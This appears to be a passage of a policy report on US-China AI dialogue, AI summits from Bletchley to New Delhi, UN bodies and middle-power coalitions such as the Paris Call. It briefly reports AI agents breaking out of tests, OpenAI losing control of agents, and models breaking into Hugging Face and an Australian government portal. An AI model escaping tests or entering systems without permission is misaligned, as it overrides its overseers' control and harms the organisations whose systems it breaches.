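The American and Chinese militaries already have channels for talking to each other, but political disputes have repeatedly interrupted them. China cancelled several regular military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Biden and Xi restored high-level military communication at Woodside that November. Biden called it "critically important" for avoiding deadly miscalculations (Chalfant, 2023, *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*).

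In both crises the equipment worked, but Beijing chose not to talk. It seems to have treated contact as a sign of good relations that it could withdraw in protest, while Washington wanted contact most when relations were bad. China could also refuse to use the AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. The United States could let the channel lapse, as Trump did with the Geneva talks.

Regular use would make the AI channel harder to abandon and reveal practical problems before a crisis. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US Launch AI Dialogue* suggests that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios and discuss what their terms mean. Both are inexpensive and reveal few secrets. An exercise could show, for instance, that a warning takes three days to get from a laboratory in San Francisco to the responsible official in Beijing.

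### Did the leaders make the talks possible?

Bessent credits Trump with directing the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). There is some support for this, since officials in both countries, especially China, are reluctant to deal with a rival without their leader's approval. The summits also gave officials deadlines, and the governments announced the channel at one of the summits. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, called the leaders' personal diplomacy important but put more weight on the working groups and crisis mechanisms, which could make stability last.

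The other explanation is that Mythos frightened both governments into talking. The timing supports this. Trump and Xi had both been in office for more than a year without their governments holding official AI talks. Within weeks of Mythos appearing in April 2026, the two governments were discussing an emergency channel under the same leaders. The state visit in May was already due, so the alarm probably just added AI to its agenda.

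New abilities don't fully explain the talks, however. In 2023, when models were far weaker, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations. Another president might therefore have kept the Geneva talks going in 2025, when there was less pressure to do so. If so, Trump's main effect was to delay the talks by more than a year and then allow them when the danger was harder to ignore. The delay may not have mattered much, since the two sides had met in Geneva only once in Biden's last eight months. But an established channel would have been useful when Mythos appeared.

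Xi's contribution is harder to judge because China has had no other leader in this period to compare him with. China's government took part in talks under Biden and announced the new dialogue before Washington did, so its interest in talking has been steadier than Washington's. But China is behind in AI and its companies want American chips, so it has reasons to keep Washington talking even if Xi does not want stricter limits on AI.

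The leaders' personal effort may also make the talks fragile. Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the three-way Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A Democratic successor could want AI talks with China but be reluctant to continue ones so closely associated with Trump.

### What each side suspects

Chinese officials have reason to doubt American sincerity because the United States asks for cooperation on safety while restricting the chips China needs. Trump's remarks add to the doubt. In the month of the Washington summit, he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect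 that the United States wants China to slow down but has no plan to slow down itself.

Beijing is also reluctant to make its talks with the United States the main forum for AI rules. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

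American officials suspect that Beijing values the talks mainly as a way to improve overall relations. In 2024 the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and according to Geopolitechs, China saw the dialogue as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. If so, China might be satisfied with regular meetings that never change how anyone builds or tests a model. Bessent has warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and in November he said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

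These suspicions do not rule out useful agreements. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of how much they value competing in AI.

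Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be the easiest subjects on which to start exchanging technical knowledge, because neither government wants third parties to gain those abilities. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so American officials would have experience to draw on. Hacking is a much more sensitive subject, because the US government accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and copying American models. But the incidents most likely to require the new channel, such as AI agents breaking out of tests, involve hacking.

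## What have wider summits and the United Nations achieved?

Most countries have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, although an AI disaster could easily reach them. Since November 2023 governments have tried to include more countries through four large AI summits and a series of United Nations meetings. These efforts have produced a scientific report, a network of government testers and some safety promises from companies, but no binding limit on what anyone may build.

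### Four hosts, four agendas

The host of an AI summit has the most influence over its subject and its declaration, so the host's politics matter a good deal. Britain wanted to be a centre for AI safety. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to get a larger share of the benefits.

| Summit | What governments wrote about severe risk | Who signed | Main absences |
|---|---|---|---|
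| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or from AI that people cannot control | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
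| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing specific | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None |

The United States and China both signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the Bletchley declaration included a warning about severe risk. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The governments that signed it promised little beyond studying the danger together and meeting again.

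Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the summit. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak told critics of the invitation that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. A Chinese vice-minister attended the first day, and a smaller group of governments met the AI companies on the second.

Sunak's invitation to China is a fairly clear case of a leader making a difference, since Truss would presumably have left China out. Its effect on the risk is much less clear. Xi had announced his own initiative on global AI governance two weeks before the summit, so the Chinese government already wanted a say. The invitation led China to sign a warning about loss of control almost three years before Xi spoke about the subject at length in Shanghai.

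The Seoul summit, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, went into more detail. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Ministers described two kinds of dangerous model. One could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and the other could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit, they hoped to have proposals ready on when such risks become severe. China signed none of the three texts. The leaders' declaration came only from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

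When Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit in February 2025, safety was no longer the main subject. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific danger they promised to address was the threat to "information integrity", mainly from false or manipulated content.

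JD Vance told the Paris audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, Business Standard reported, but for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while Keir Starmer's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

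Vance's speech, often treated as the moment when governments gave up on AI safety, cannot explain the weakness of the Paris statement. Macron's government had chosen most of the agenda in 2024, before Trump took office, and the statement left out severe risks even though the Americans did not sign it. The change of president is probably why the United States did not sign, since Joe Biden's administration had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. Vance also made it clear to the next host that the United States would probably not sign an ambitious text on safety either.

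Narendra Modi's government got both powers to sign in New Delhi by asking very little of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Governments mostly "take note" of platforms for sharing tools, research and training, and the passage on security favours voluntary, industry-led measures. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out a day later than expected and that the week was stronger on investment than on commitments.

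*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. A government whose citizens can't afford the technology has good reason to want that. But the hazards looked less theoretical after Claude Mythos appeared within two months of the summit and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Which promises did they keep?

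Governments have kept the promises that required only research or meetings. In Seoul, ministers said they looked forward to seeing the final version of an international scientific report before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published it in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. In Paris, governments reaffirmed that they would set up a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and both were running by July 2026.

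The network of testing institutes has also survived. Ten governments and the EU agreed at Seoul to launch it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They intended to share information about models, monitor incidents and make their testing methods compatible. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as have the American and British institutes.

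Shared methods are useful because a laboratory in Ottawa can make more use of a result from Tokyo if both ran the same test. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied could report its results but had no power to act on them.

Ministers had hoped to propose thresholds for unacceptable AI risk by February 2025, but they did not deliver them, and the Paris statement contains none. Without these thresholds, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

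At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and most of the other large developers published plans for doing this, though several signatories missed the deadline, which was the Paris summit.

It is harder to tell whether the companies have kept the second promise, because each one sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, the kind of restraint the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage. OpenAI had a published safety plan too, yet it lost control of agents in tests dozens of times. OpenAI may never have crossed its own threshold, which would suggest the threshold was too high or covered the wrong things.

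### The crowded year of 2026

Governments now have many places to discuss AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important ones. The main forums and texts of 2026 differ widely in membership and have little legal force.

| Forum or text | Who took part | What it commits them to |
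|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | Seven rich democracies and the EU, with five partner countries and AI executives as guests | Declarations on subjects such as children's safety online; no limits on frontier models |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, Washington, June | The United States and 34 other countries | A shared pro-growth approach |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | All 193 UN members | One more session, in May 2027 |
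| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Setting up a body for cooperation, probably in Shanghai |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | The Council, which has 15 members | Nothing, without a resolution |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | At least 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing; it asks companies and governments to act |
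| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies on the list of 10 November | Political promises on testing, shutdown and warnings |

At Évian, Macron brought the heads of AI companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. They discussed incident sharing and infrastructure, according to Tanner and colleagues, but the leaders' texts set no rules for frontier models. A week later Washington convened a larger group to promote rapid adoption, and in July Beijing gained its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperating on innovation, which is a much looser purpose than enforcing safety rules. A country that wants chips, investment or technical help from either power has a reason to join that power's group, whatever it thinks about safety.

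The closest thing to a binding international agreement on AI is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. Even if it came into force, it would do little about frontier risks because it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

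### Can the United Nations move fast enough?

The UN has the widest membership and so the best claim to speak for countries that build no frontier models. Its scientific panel has 40 members from every region, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel warned that AI's capacity to do software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because it thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

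That caution helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it leaves the decisions to the Global Dialogue, which meets rarely. The General Assembly has authorised only two sessions so far, and if the panel's estimate is right, AI's capacity for software tasks will be roughly three to six times greater at the second than at the first.

Governments also want different things from the dialogue. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

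The Security Council can act faster, and its resolutions can bind every UN member. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a debate in September 2025 at which members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. Resilience is closer to preparing for powerful AI than to limiting it.

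France pressed the Security Council to take up AI again in September 2026, and the Council discussed it on the 23rd, the day Xi's state visit to Washington began. A meeting alone creates no obligations, and either the United States or China could veto a binding resolution. The Stimson Center complains more broadly that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram.

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue in July by calling for a global system to govern AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading governments. The dialogue in May 2027 would be the obvious place to negotiate, but 193 governments are unlikely to settle how to inspect AI laboratories in a two-day session. They might agree on something smaller, such as a common definition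 of a serious incident.

### A coalition without the two largest powers

In September 2026 a few leaders tried to move faster by starting with governments that already agreed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a joint plan, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney wanted a global "technology stability" body. The leaders and aides who spoke to the Journal saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks.

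Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. They and other leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

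The signatories included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Anthony Albanese signed less than two weeks after learning that an OpenAI model had entered an Australian government portal. Friedrich Merz also signed, five months after promising to free German industry from much of the AI Act. Leaders evidently find it easier to support strict tests for foreign developers than rules for their own manufacturers.

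Macron's Paris Call, agreed on 9 November, brought in companies as well as countries. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. By the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That version omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

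The most useful promise in the Paris Call is that developers will build ways to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. Many laws on released products don't cover such testing. Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

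Other parts are weaker. Companies will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment has little effect in a country that has none. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text was too weak. CeSIA has a point, since the signatories set no common limits on risk.

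### What can middle powers do by themselves?

Schwab and colleagues define AI middle powers as places that have no frontier developer but have a sizeable market, regional influence or rules that others copy. The companies they most want to regulate are based elsewhere. The paper summarises Anton Leicht's argument that the AI Act has faltered and that no international agreement can bind an American government determined to control its own AI industry. He thinks middle powers should regulate how people use AI within their borders and stop trying to constrain its development.

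The Paris Call is a partial answer to Leicht, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it even though the US government did not. These companies want to sell abroad, and they may prefer one set of expectations to dozens. But companies are most willing to sign promises that require little of them, and middle powers have not yet shown that they can secure more demanding ones.

How far strict European rules affect other countries depends largely on whether a company can treat each market separately. Schwab and colleagues describe research on both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, so strict rules in Europe need not change anything elsewhere. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market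 would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument is more convincing for frontier safety, because a developer that secures a model against theft or trains it to refuse help with weapons has little reason to undo that work for customers outside Europe. However, it could avoid a strict market or release its models there later.

Middle powers might also be useful as go-betweens. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives the examples of South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both Washington and Beijing. Tran argues that because neither power can easily check the other's AI, a trusted third country could certify that a model meets a standard. A Singaporean inspector could, for instance, tell both sides whether a laboratory had kept within an agreed limit, without revealing anything else. Britain's AI Security Institute already has some of the necessary experience,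 since it has tested both American and Chinese models. But a broker can't make the two powers want to cooperate, and Trump and Xi have so far preferred to deal with each other directly.

Foreign testers also depend on permission. Washington can cut off their access at short notice, as it showed in June 2026 when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. A coalition of middle powers could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call. But the Netherlands also joined America's Pax Silica group in June, and it would risk severe retaliation if it withheld the machines to force American companies to accept safety tests.

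Chatham House, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects serious global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If so, the most valuable thing middle powers can do is build those institutions now. A shared warning system would be a good start. Australia waited twelve weeks to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. Middle powers could agree to pass on any such report within a day, without needing consent from the United States or China. They could also make prompt reporting a condition of government contracts, which would give OpenAI and its rivals a commercial reason to comply.
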